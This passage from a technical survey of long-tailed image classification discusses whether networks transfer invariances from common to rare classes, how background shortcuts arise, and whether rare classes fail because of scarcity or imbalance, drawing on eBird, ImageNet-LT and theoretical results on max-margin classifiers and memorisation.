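The table separates the two faults better than comparisons between papers do, because one group ran all these tests with the same kind of network. Weight decay in the first stage raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points, but few-shot accuracy by only 2. Rescaling the final layer then adds 4.8 points overall and 15.6 on few-shot classes. Both positions are therefore partly right. Plain training produces features that could be much better, but the bias of the final layer also keeps the classifier from using most of what those features contain about the rarest classes.

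The model in the last row has the best features and a corrected final layer, and its overall accuracy is 2.2 points higher than that of the version without the fixed layer. Almost all of that gain is on many- and medium-shot classes. Few-shot accuracy rises only from 29.5 to 29.9 per cent and remains 44 points below many-shot accuracy. Making the features easier to separate in general did little to help the model recognise classes with fewer than twenty images.

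## Does what a network learns from common classes carry over to rare ones?

A network can learn some of what it needs to recognise a rare class from the common ones. Rotating a photograph or dimming the light affects the image of a speedboat in much the same way as that of a dog. Changes like these, which leave the class the same, are called nuisance transformations. The common classes contain thousands of examples of them. A network that learned from those classes to ignore lighting would not need to see a rare class, such as ducks, in every kind of light.

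Nuisance transformations, such as changes in lighting, help show whether a network fails on rare classes because it lacks data or because it uses the data poorly. If a duck species has five training photographs and none shows the female, no method can learn from them what she looks like. But the dataset shows how lighting changes an image, though mostly in other classes. A network that copes with lighting changes on common classes but not on rare ones has failed to generalise across classes.

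### Invariance and class size

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested for this failure. Nobody has a full list of the nuisance transformations in ordinary photographs, so they added known ones to Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They made three versions of the dataset: one with each character rotated by a random angle, one with the black background replaced by a random dark shade, and one with the strokes made thicker or thinner. They applied one random transformation to each image before training, so in the rotated version a class with five images shows only five angles.

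Zhou and colleagues then deleted images until each class's size was proportional to the inverse square of its rank, with a minimum of five images per class. This left 7,864 training images, with 4,828 in the largest class and only five in each of about twenty classes. They repeated the procedure with 30 random orderings of the classes, so the results don't depend on which characters happened to be common.

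A network is invariant to a transformation if its predicted probabilities stay the same when the input is transformed. For each class $k$, Zhou and colleagues measured the average change as

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \hat P(j \mid x)\,\log\frac{\hat P(j \mid x)}{\hat P(j \mid x')}\right],$$

where $x$ is a test image from the class, $x'$ is a randomly transformed copy, and $\hat P$ is the network's prediction. Complete invariance gives zero. With two classes, a fall from 90 to 60 per cent in the probability of the correct class contributes 0.23, and a fall from 90 to 10 per cent contributes 1.76.

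For all three transformations, invariance declined as classes got smaller. The networks handled rotation for common characters but not for rare ones. A small ResNet and a simpler convolutional network showed the same pattern.

Re-sampling helped a little. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary sampling for the first 30 epochs and class-balanced sampling for the last 20. The network generally became more invariant on classes of a given size, but the difference between large and small classes remained. Re-sampling repeats the five images of a rare class more often, but always at the same five angles.

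In these datasets, smaller classes have fewer original characters and fewer transformations. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues built a control dataset with five original characters in every class, and enlarged the bigger classes only by adding more transformed copies of those five. Invariance was still lower in smaller classes, so the main cause was the variety of transformations within a class, not the number of original characters.

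Even with this control, the bigger classes still have more training images, so ordinary training favours them. Test images from rare classes therefore probably lie closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in the features can cause a large change in the probabilities. This effect may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it, since the decline in the main experiment persisted under re-sampling.

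*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin, 2024) examines a similar problem mathematically. The training set contains every rotation of some classes but only some rotations of the others. The theory covers infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods in that they compare images using a similarity measure that training does not change. Such a network classifies the partly seen classes correctly if the classes are distinct enough and the rotated versions of each image are close enough together. An unseen rotation then resembles one the network has seen in the same class, so success does not require a general rule about rotation.

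Perin concludes that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry not built into their architecture. Networks of ordinary width can change their features during training, so the theory does not cover them directly. But in experiments with rotated MNIST digits, three standard types of network failed as the theory predicts.

### A second network that learns the variation

If the common classes contain the missing variation, perhaps another network can extract it. Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator on the same long-tailed dataset to produce altered versions of an image without being told its class. They called the method generative invariance transfer. While training the classifier, they replaced up to half of each batch with altered versions, usually only for classes below a chosen size.

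The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained with LDAM and delayed re-sampling. For the last column, the researchers applied the true transformation afresh each time the network saw an image, so every class had unlimited variety. They could do this only where they had chosen the transformation themselves.

| Dataset | No generator | With generator | True transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
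| Characters, background shade | 54.1 | 58.9 | 54.5 |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 50.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| GTSRB-LT (German traffic signs) | 77.3 | 81.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 76.7 | 78.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 43.2 | 44.4 | – |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 20.5 | 22.0 | – |

Unlimited variety in stroke thickness removes about a fifth of the network's errors. The generator achieves nearly two thirds of that gain using only the original training images, so the classifier could have learned more from them about how thickness varies.

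Invariance to background shade was also lower for smaller classes, but the true transformation raises accuracy by only 0.4 points, less than the measurement uncertainty. A network can therefore be less invariant on rare classes without losing much accuracy there. The generator's 4.8-point gain must come from something other than this invariance, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

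The gains on photographs are also hard to attribute to transfer alone. RandAugment, which applies a fixed menu of image changes, reached 45.5 per cent on CIFAR-100-LT with cross-entropy and delayed re-sampling, compared with 42.7 for the generator. With LDAM, the generator did better by one point. On iNaturalist, which has thousands of similar species, the generator did not help. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator would be needed to vary the images without losing the details that identify each species.

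### When the background identifies the class

A nuisance such as background can do more harm when it happens to appear in all of a class's training images. Suppose 60 per cent of speedboat photographs show open sea. The chance that five random ones all do is about 8 per cent, and for 500 it is almost zero. But photographs have many incidental properties, including the weather, the camera angle and other objects in view. If 30 independent properties are each present in 60 per cent of a class's photographs, the chance that five training images all share at least one of them is 91 per cent.

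If that property is uncommon in other classes, it predicts the rare class in training as well as the object does. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A network that relies on one can fit every training image and still misclassify a speedboat in a harbour. Shortcuts are one reason new images of a rare class can have different features from its training images.

Two papers from 2026 looked for shortcuts in trained networks. Wan and colleagues used class activation maps, which show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Before a convolutional network averages its features over the image, it has a value $A_k(u)$ for each feature $k$ at each location $u$. The map for class $c$ is

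$$M_c(u) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(u),$$

with negative values usually set to zero, where $w_{ck}$ is the weight of feature $k$ for that class. Wan and colleagues compared the maps of a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT with those of a network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-100. The two networks' maps for the correct class were very similar on common classes and much less similar on rare ones.

This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced network's maps do not locate the object perfectly, and that confusion between similar classes can also change a map. Weights learned from five images would differ from weights learned from 500 even if no background cue were involved.

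Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, used a pretrained network to mark object and background regions. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, they measured the distance between a class's average background features in a network trained on the long-tailed data and in one trained on balanced data. They also measured the share of the gradient that came from background regions, and how far that share rose above its average early in training.

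| Measurement after plain training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between background features | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Rise in the background's share of the gradient | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The background features of rare classes are only slightly further from those of the balanced network. The difference is much clearer in the gradient, where the background gains influence during training mainly on few-shot classes.

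To reduce this influence, Chen and colleagues cut out a region likely to contain the object and place it on another image. They also give less weight to locations whose features look like background. With plain cross-entropy, the two steps together raised few-shot accuracy from 9.1 to 23.9 per cent, while many-shot accuracy hardly changed. With BCL, a stronger method, few-shot accuracy rose from 33.1 to 40.3 per cent.

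Chen and colleagues also altered the test images of ImageNet-LT. A network trained with BCL classified 20.2 per cent of images correctly from the background alone, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. With their method, this fell to 18.9 per cent, and accuracy on objects moved to a different background rose from 31.2 to 38.2 per cent. These results show that networks use backgrounds, but they combine all classes, so they don't show whether networks do so more for rare ones.

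The method also added between 1.4 and 2.1 points on balanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so reliance on backgrounds also affects classes that are not rare. Removing background cues seems to explain only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues used a pretrained segmentation model to find the object, BCL's overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was 52.4 per cent, barely above the 52.2 per cent for randomly chosen regions. A selector trained to choose useful regions reached 54.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that partial views of an object make better training examples than complete ones, which is a general benefit of augmentation.

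### Rare combinations of common parts

Under other conditions, learning from common examples can carry over to rare ones almost perfectly. In *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022) show this with artificial sentences. They divide a vocabulary of 150 words equally among five concepts, such as dairy, meat and vegetable. From a sequence of nine concepts, they generate sentences by choosing a random word for each concept.

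Each of the 1,000 categories contains one common sequence and one rare one. In the basic experiment, the training set has five sentences from each common sequence and one from each rare sequence. The test uses new sentences from the rare sequences. In a five-word version, the only training example might be "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" and the test "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". Both follow the sequence dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable, but they have different words in every position. With nine words, the test sentence differs from the training example in every position about 74 per cent of the time.

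Laurent and colleagues prove that no fixed set of features can handle this problem in general. Suppose someone chooses the features without knowing which words belong to which concept, and a classifier then gives each new sentence the category of the most similar training sentence. With $m$ training sentences from each rare sequence, the error rate on new ones, averaged over all possible tasks, is at least

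$$1 - 0.015\,m - 0.001 .$$

That is 98.4 per cent with one training sentence and 92.4 per cent with five, so more rare examples barely help. But if the features replace each word with its concept, every sentence from the same sequence gets identical features. One training example is then enough for perfect accuracy, as long as different categories use different sequences.

A neural network can learn such features from the data. In the experiments, it classified 99.8 per cent of the new rare sentences correctly after training on one example of each rare sequence. With the best possible fixed features, the nearest-neighbour rule reached 0.7 per cent accuracy and a linear max-margin classifier reached 0.6 per cent. The choice of final classifier mattered little, since the nearest-neighbour rule reached 99.9 per cent on the network's learned features.

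Transfer works so well here because the rare sentences consist of common words. Each word appears about 300 times in the common sentences. The network also processes every word with the same parameters, wherever it occurs. Once it has learned from common sentences that butter and cheese are interchangeable, it treats them alike in rare ones too. Standard image networks have no comparable way to treat rotated and upright strokes alike, which may be why the rotated characters gave such a different result.

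The sentences also lack some difficulties of long-tailed classification. All 1,000 categories are the same size, and only the sequences within them are rare, so the class prior does not disadvantage the rare examples. Laurent and colleagues also chose an architecture that suits the data's structure. Their theorem shows that this problem requires learned features, while the network's success is an experimental result. Neither implies that an image classifier will find equally useful features for a rare species.

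### Borrowing variation from common classes

Several methods for long-tailed data pass on variation directly instead of relying on the network to do so. In its simplest form, the idea is to create a new feature vector for a rare class:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \bar z_{\text{rare}} + (z_{\text{common}} - \bar z_{\text{common}}) .$$

The part in brackets is the difference between one common example and the average of its class. Adding it to the rare class's average gives a new example that differs from that average in the same way. Wan and colleagues describe several related methods. One turns images of common classes into synthetic examples of rare ones, another estimates a rare class's spread from that of similar common classes, and a third pastes rare objects onto backgrounds from common classes.

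*Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (2020) uses class activation maps to divide each image's features into those that matter for its class and those that do not. For each image from a rare class, it finds the three classes that the network most easily confuses with that class. It then combines the image's important features with unimportant ones from images of those three classes, and retrains the final layer on the mixtures.

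With ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy from 70.2 to 77.1 per cent on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 200, and from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100. Some of the gain probably comes from the second stage of training, which uses equal numbers of rare and common examples. On ImageNet-LT, the method reached 14.7 per cent accuracy on few-shot classes, below the 18.5 per cent reached by an earlier method from Liu and colleagues.

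All these methods assume that rare classes vary in the same ways as common ones. The assumption can be wrong even for simple changes. Zhou and colleagues found that randomly mirroring images, a standard augmentation for photographs, lowered accuracy on both handwritten characters and traffic signs. Unlike a photograph of a dog, a character may no longer belong to the same class once it is mirrored.

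### Is transfer absent or only weak?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that networks transfer invariances poorly, which is a weaker claim than that they do not transfer them at all. To measure how much carries over, one could train a second network on the same classes but leave the common characters upright. Let $D_0$ be the change in its predictions when someone rotates a rare character. Let $D_{\text{rare}}$ and $D_{\text{common}}$ be the changes for rare and common characters in a network trained with rotation in every class. The share of the invariance that carries over is then

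$$\frac{D_0 - D_{\text{rare}}}{D_0 - D_{\text{common}}} .$$

This share is 0 if rotated common characters do not help the rare classes, and 1 if rare classes become as invariant as common ones. Zhou and colleagues measured $D_{\text{rare}}$ and $D_{\text{common}}$ but not $D_0$. Suppose the two measured values were 1.0 and 0.2. If $D_0$ were also 1.0, nothing would have carried over, but if it were 3.0, the share would be 71 per cent. Their results therefore show that transfer is incomplete, but not how much occurs.

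Other evidence suggests that much does carry over. On ImageNet-LT, Kang and colleagues raised few-shot accuracy to about 30 per cent by correcting only the final layer. The features came from ordinary training, in which common classes supply most of the images. The network had fewer than twenty images of each rare class, which is probably too few to distinguish it this well among a thousand classes unless most of what the network used was learned from other classes.

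Wan and colleagues found more direct evidence in their activation maps. For each image of a rare class, they also computed the long-tailed network's map for the common class to which it assigned the highest probability. This map resembled the balanced network's map for the correct class more closely than the long-tailed network's map for the correct class did. The long-tailed network's two maps use the same features and differ only in the final layer's weights. The features therefore already contained better information about which parts of the image were relevant, but the weights for the rare class used it poorly.

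The method trains the rare class's map to resemble a weighted average of maps for several likely common classes, with more weight on smooth and concentrated maps. Adding it to BCL raised accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT from 36.3 to 39.6 per cent. A fixed mask over the centre of the image worked less well than the common classes' maps, so the gain does not come simply from directing attention to the middle.

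A common class can help with a rare one even when the two are unrelated. On iNaturalist, the chosen common classes were taxonomically unrelated to the correct species for 32 per cent of the rare-class images, but accuracy on those images still rose from 67.3 to 69.9 per cent. For these images, the common classes probably helped the network find the organism in the picture rather than identify its species.

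## Is the cause too few rare examples or too many common ones?

A rare class may do badly because it has few examples (scarcity) or because other classes have many more (imbalance). Common examples teach the network features that it can also use for rare classes, but they also make it favour common classes when an image is ambiguous, so having many of them could help or harm rare classes. The standard benchmarks can't separate scarcity from imbalance, because their smallest classes have both problems.

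To help tell the two causes apart, an experimenter can keep the rare examples fixed and vary the number of common ones, enlarge every class without changing the imbalance ratio, cut every class to the size of the smallest, or train on the rare classes alone.

### More common examples, the same rare ones

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, ran versions of all four comparisons on photographs from eBird, a site where birdwatchers record sightings. They fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, to recognise 1,000 species. In the table, 100 species form the head and 900 form the tail, and species in the same group have the same number of training images. Accuracies are in per cent. The last column gives accuracy when the network had to choose among the tail species only.

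| Images per head species | Images per tail species | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | Tail accuracy, tail species only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 68.9 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 86.1 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 65.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 84.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |

When each tail species had ten images, a hundredfold increase in head images raised tail accuracy from 34.0 to 38.6 per cent. A tenfold increase lowered tail accuracy by less than a percentage point when each tail species had 100 images. Van Horn and Perona also tried a head of only ten species. Increasing the number of images for each of those species from 10 to 10,000 raised tail accuracy from 33.2 to 34.8 per cent, even though the head then made up nine tenths of the dataset.

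The small net change combines two larger, opposing effects. When the network chose among tail species only, the extra head images raised tail accuracy from 35.0 to 50.9 per cent, a gain of about 16 points from better features. Letting the network choose head species as well lowered tail accuracy by 12 points with the extra head images, but by only one point when every species had ten images. The extra images therefore also removed about 11 points by strengthening the competition from head species.

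Van Horn and Perona conclude that transfer from head to tail is negligible. That is nearly true of the final predictions, but not of the features. Their network also had useful features from ImageNet before it was trained on any birds from eBird, so a network trained from scratch might gain more from the head.

### A larger dataset with the same ratio

The imbalance ratio alone does not determine tail accuracy. The second and fifth rows of the table both have a ratio of 10, but every species in the fifth row has ten times as many images. With the extra images, tail accuracy rises from 34.5 to 71.5 per cent, and the gap between head and tail shrinks from 34 points to 13. With ten head species and a ratio of 100, the same tenfold increase raises tail accuracy from 34.2 to 71.0 per cent. The three regimes that Lyu and colleagues found in their Gaussian model also depend on the number of rare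 examples per dimension.

On balanced eBird datasets, every tenfold increase in images per species at least halved the error rate. At that rate, a class with a hundredth as many images as another would have about four times its error rate, even if the loss and the final layer favoured neither class. Collecting more images would be slow. Van Horn and Perona estimate that birdwatchers would need 100 years to supply 10,000 images for each of the 2,000 most photographed species.

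The largest long-tailed eBird dataset had 550,692 images of 2,215 species, and the network's average error rate was 48.6 per cent. Van Horn and Perona estimate from the results on balanced datasets that the error rate would have been about 27 per cent if the same number of images had been spread evenly, at about 249 per species.

An uneven spread leaves tail classes short of images, but it does not necessarily produce worse features. *How Sensitive are Meta-Learners to Dataset Imbalance?* (2021) compares two training sets of about the same total size, drawn from the same 900 ImageNet classes, one with 137 images per class and the other with between 20 and 1,300. Models were then tested on learning new classes from a few examples each. The baseline method scored 62.6 per cent after balanced training and 62.5 after long-tailed training, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty.

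This comparison with a balanced training set of similar size was missing from Kang and colleagues' argument that imbalance does little harm to features. It supports their view for classes the network has never seen, but it doesn't test the rare training classes, whose few images the network may have overfitted.

### Training on the tail alone

If common examples did more harm than good, a network trained without them should do better on the tail. Van Horn and Perona tested this on four datasets whose class sizes followed the shape of the full eBird collection. The table shows percentage accuracy on tail species.

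| Tail species | Trained on all, choosing among all | Trained on all, choosing among tail | Trained on tail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| 343 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 52.1 |
| 478 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 46.1 |
| 2,115 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 53.0 |

When both networks choose among the same tail species, the jointly trained network scores higher than the one trained only on the tail on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. The tail-only network scores 0.3 to 3.3 points higher when the jointly trained network also has to rule out head species, which makes its task harder.

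*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* proposes that the field judge a long-tailed method successful only if it does better on a tail class than few-shot learning from that class's own examples. Gains from pretraining on a large outside dataset would not count. This standard is useful because a method can improve on plain cross-entropy merely by undoing harm from the common classes, without learning anything from them.

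But the result depends on which classes the two learners have to distinguish. If the tail-only network is the few-shot learner, ordinary joint training fails on all four eBird datasets when head species are among the possible answers and passes on all four when they are excluded. The standard also ignores accuracy on the head classes, so a method could pass while making that accuracy much worse.

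### The case against scarcity

Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, reach the opposite conclusion, that imbalance matters more than scarcity. They trained a small ResNet on all of ImageNet-LT and then, starting from its features, trained three networks called experts, one each for the many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot classes. Class sizes vary much less within each group than across the full dataset.

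To find the best these experts could do, the researchers used an oracle that supplied each test image's group. Few-shot accuracy rose from 5.7 per cent with the original network to 45.7 per cent, not far below the 54.2 per cent for many-shot classes. On Places-LT, it rose from 9.0 to 46.5 per cent, almost matching many-shot accuracy. If a handful of images is enough to reach this level, a shortage of examples can't be the main obstacle.

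However, the oracle also makes the task much easier, because the few-shot expert chooses among ImageNet-LT's 136 few-shot classes instead of all 1,000 classes. A shorter list can raise accuracy substantially even without imbalance. In the eBird experiments, with ten images for every species, accuracy on the 100 species in the head group was 25.8 per cent when the network chose among all 1,000 species and 49.0 per cent when it chose among those 100. A large part of the oracle's 40-point gain could therefore come from the shorter list.

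A usable classifier must also identify which group of classes an image belongs to. The combination of experts with the best overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT reached only 18.9 per cent on few-shot classes. Another combination reached 39.1 per cent on those classes, but its many-shot accuracy was 25.3 per cent, less than half the original network's.

### Cutting every class to the size of the smallest

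Discarding common examples removes the imbalance without adding any rare ones. In the eBird experiments, cutting the 100 head species from 1,000 images each to 10 reduced head accuracy from 86.1 to 25.8 per cent and tail accuracy from 38.6 to 34.0 per cent. Showing every species equally often, without discarding anything, also lowered tail accuracy, to 33.5 per cent.

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, tested discarding on a larger scale. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a random image of a class gets a higher score for that class than a random image of another class, averaged over all classes. Random scores give 50 per cent. In these ImageNet experiments, each majority class had 1,000 images. The last row gives averages over three runs.

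| Minority classes | Images in each | Plain training | Minority images repeated | Majority images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 20 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 10 | 90.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

Discarding images gave the lowest score in every row. In the third case it removed 99,000 of 109,000 images, although results varied by more than four points between runs. These averages include the majority classes, which lost most of their data, so they don't show the effect on the minority classes alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarding sometimes beat plain training when most of the classes were small.

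Buda and colleagues also argue that imbalance does harm beyond reducing the total number of examples. They compared two datasets of equal size with the same imbalance ratio. Performance dropped much more when half the classes were large and half were small than when class sizes fell in even steps.

This shows that the total number of images doesn't explain the difference, but scarcity within classes still could. On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50, the first dataset has five classes with 100 images each. The second has only one class that small, and the next smallest has 644 images. Repeating minority-class images adds no information, yet it improved performance in almost all cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is better evidence that imbalance has a separate effect. Repetition never restored the performance of the full dataset, so the missing images mattered too.

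### Why discarding data can help

Discarding examples may lose information, but it also changes the max-margin solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) finds a compensating benefit in that change.

Suppose the input is a single number. There are $p$ common examples centred on $-\mu$ and $m$ rare ones centred on $+\mu$, with the same symmetrical spread. If the training examples are separable, the max-margin threshold lies midway between the largest common example and the smallest rare one. Let $M_n$ be the distance from the centre of a class to the most extreme of $n$ examples on the side facing the other class. The threshold is then

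$$\theta = \frac{(-\mu + M_p) + (\mu - M_m)}{2} = \frac{M_p - M_m}{2} .$$

Balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold is 0. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, so $M_p$ is larger than $M_m$ and the threshold moves towards the rare class.

For normal distributions with a variance of 1, the most extreme of 10,000 examples is typically about 3.7 from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 is about 2.3. The threshold is therefore near 0.7. If $\mu$ is 3.2, the classifier misses about 0.6 per cent of new rare examples, nine times as many as with a threshold of 0. Discarding 9,900 common examples makes the two extremes similar and typically brings the threshold back to within about 0.3 of 0.

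The effect depends on the tails of the distribution of inputs within each class:

- With a uniform distribution of width 1, no example can be more than 0.5 from the centre. A sample of 100 already comes within about 0.01 of that edge, so 9,900 more examples move the threshold by only about 0.005. Discarding them makes no real difference.
- With normal tails, the threshold moves noticeably, but the shift shrinks slowly as both classes grow at a fixed ratio. With a million common and 10,000 rare examples, it is about 0.5.
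- With two-sided exponential tails, the shift is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(p/m)$ in units of the distribution's scale. At a ratio of 100 it stays at 2.3, however large the dataset.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove general results for distributions with a finite edge and for those with normal-like or exponential tails, but they do not analyse heavier, power-law tails. Their theorems assume that the training data are separable. The classes must therefore lie further apart as the sample size grows if the tails are normal-like or exponential, but a fixed distance is enough if the distributions have a finite edge.

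In one dimension, discarding examples only moves the threshold, which you could do directly without losing any data. When there are rare groups inside each class, discarding examples can also change the direction of the boundary. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, contains mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A max-margin classifier trained on all the data can rely partly on the background, because the larger groups contain the more extreme examples. In the theory, balancing the groups removes this reliance for normal distributions, but is unnecessary for uniform ones because the classifier doesn't rely on the background even when trained on all the data.

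The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all the data, then retrained its final layer on a subset with groups of equal size. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 63 to 88 per cent. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare, it rose from 36 to 83 per cent. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95 to 91 per cent. The gains were similar when the researchers reduced the features to four dimensions, which is closer to the theory's conditions.

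But the features in these experiments were learned from the full datasets, so the results support discarding common examples only when fitting the final layer. Together with the eBird results, they suggest that common examples are most useful for learning features and most harmful when placing the boundary.

### Errors that only more data can prevent

Vitaly Feldman's 2020 theory supports the view that the cause is too few rare examples. It divides the data into many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in flight, whose frequencies have a long tail. Each subpopulation has a correct label, and the labels of the others give little information about it. A classifier can therefore only guess the labels of subpopulations missing from the training set. If a subpopulation appears once, that example is almost the only evidence of its label.

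A standard estimate, the Good–Turing formula, gives the size of both problems. Suppose $N_1$ subpopulations appear exactly once among $n$ training examples and $N_2$ appear exactly twice. The probabilities that a new example belongs to a subpopulation seen never or once are about

$$\frac{N_1}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2N_2}{n} .$$

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples includes 1,000 subpopulations seen once and 400 seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate is then that about 10 per cent of new examples will come from subpopulations missing from the training set, and about 8 per cent from subpopulations seen only once. No method can do better than guess on the first group. A classifier that treats single examples as noise will also do badly on the second.

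Feldman proves that when the frequencies have a long tail, a classifier must memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A classifier memorises an example if it labels it correctly only because that example was in the training set. Fitting all five training images of a tail class is therefore not a mistake in itself, even if it helps with only a few new images.

The amount of unavoidable error depends on how separate the subpopulations are. In Laurent and colleagues' artificial sentences, a network could classify new sentences from a rare sequence after a single example because it had learned what the words meant elsewhere. But if a network does not carry invariance to rotation over to rare classes, it has to see each angle separately, as if each were another subpopulation.

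Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, separate the two sources of error in a different way. They consider two classes and methods that add copied or artificial rare examples until the classes are balanced. Their excess error is the loss on balanced data above the lowest achievable loss. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they prove that

$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \text{rate}_N(\text{balanced}) + \text{cost of transfer},$$

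where $N$ is the total number of training examples. The first term is the error to expect after training on $N$ examples from a balanced distribution. The cost of transfer reflects how far the added examples differ from the true distribution of the rare class.

If the method repeats rare examples at random, the cost of transfer is roughly the error rate for learning from the $N_1$ original rare examples. If this rate falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, then with 10,000 common and 100 rare examples, the first term is about 0.01 and the cost of transfer about 0.1, so nearly all of the bound comes from the shortage of rare examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the guarantee is the same as for a balanced dataset of 200 examples. Xia and Klusowski prove a similar guarantee for discarding common examples.

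Adding artificial examples can increase the error. SMOTE creates a new rare example at a random point on the line between an existing one and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. This adds a term of about $N_1^{-1/d}$ to the bound on the error, where $N_1$ is the number of real rare examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving that term requires 1,024 times as many real rare examples.

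These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the other 9,900 common examples are useless. The bounds also depend on how flexible the classifier is, and may be too loose to be informative for a network that can fit almost any labelling. The analysis covers only two classes, so it leaves out the main benefit in the eBird data, where images of many other species improved the features.

### Easy rare classes and hard common ones

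Differences in class size do not explain all differences in accuracy. When every eBird species had 100 images, accuracy was 65.2 per cent on the 100 head species, which receive extra images in the long-tailed versions, and 72.2 per cent on the others. The head species were therefore harder to classify, and a simple comparison of head and tail accuracy understates the effect of the extra images.

Larger differences appear on balanced ImageNet. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 correctly classified every ostrich image but only 16 per cent of "screen" images. They ranked the classes by this network's accuracy and split them into three equal groups, which averaged 93.1, 81.1 and 59.4 per cent. A more accurate network of a different type, ViT-B, still scored 95.4 per cent on the easiest group and 68.9 on the hardest. With only 50 test images per class, chance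 partly explains the most extreme results, but it cannot explain such large differences between groups of over 300 classes.

Networks make different errors on hard classes and rare classes. On balanced data, they tend to assign too many images from other classes to the hard ones, whose features vary more and overlap with those of other classes. On long-tailed data, they assign too few images to the rare classes. Raising a class's scores because its accuracy is low could therefore help a rare class but increase false alarms for a hard one.

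Ma, Jiao and colleagues note in *Curvature-Balanced Feature Manifold Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* that earlier studies found some tail classes easier than some head classes. They propose that a class's difficulty depends on how sharply the surface formed by its features curves. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, classes with more curved surfaces had lower accuracy, and this correlation grew stronger during training. However, each dataset has only ten classes, and the correlation doesn't establish that curvature causes the errors.

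### How much each comparison assigns to quantity

The comparisons give very different answers, partly because they remove the imbalance in different ways. For the enlarged dataset, the share in the table is the part of the head–tail gap that disappeared, while for tail-only training and the oracle it is the part that remained. For the comparison restricted to tail species, it is the part of the possible improvement that required ten times as many tail images.

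| Comparison | Result | Share assigned to quantity |
|---|---|---|
| More head images, ten per tail species (eBird) | Tail accuracy does not fall | All |
| Every class ten times larger, ratio 10 (eBird) | Head–tail gap falls from 34 to 13 points | About 60% |
| Every class cut to ten images (eBird) | Tail accuracy falls by 5 points | All |
| Training on the tail alone (eBird) | Tail accuracy rises by 0.3 to 3.3 points | 91–99% |
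| Choosing among tail species only (eBird) | Tail accuracy rises by 3 to 12 points | 66–92% |
| Experts with an oracle (ImageNet-LT) | Many–few gap falls from 49 to 9 points | About 17% |

The oracle's low figure is the least reliable because the oracle had fewer possible answers to choose from. Logit adjustment on ImageNet-LT keeps all 1,000 classes as possible answers, and it left 33 of 57 points, or 58 per cent. That remainder also includes any damage to the features, so the shortage of rare examples may account for less than 58 per cent. The eBird figures come from a pretrained network, whose features depended less on the new data.

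The error cannot be split into one percentage due to scarcity and another due to imbalance, because the two effects do not simply add up. In Mor and Carmon's model, when the rare class has five training examples and the common class has 500, the max-margin solution has a 41 per cent chance of giving a new rare-class example a higher score for the common class. Cutting the common class to five examples lowers this chance to 6 per cent, so imbalance seems to cause most of the error. Giving the rare class 500 examples instead lowers it almost to zero, so scarcity seems to cause all of it.

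If the rare class has $n$ examples, the common class has $R$ times as many and both have signal strength $\lambda$, margin adjustment changes this probability to

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1/n + 1/(Rn)}}\right).$$

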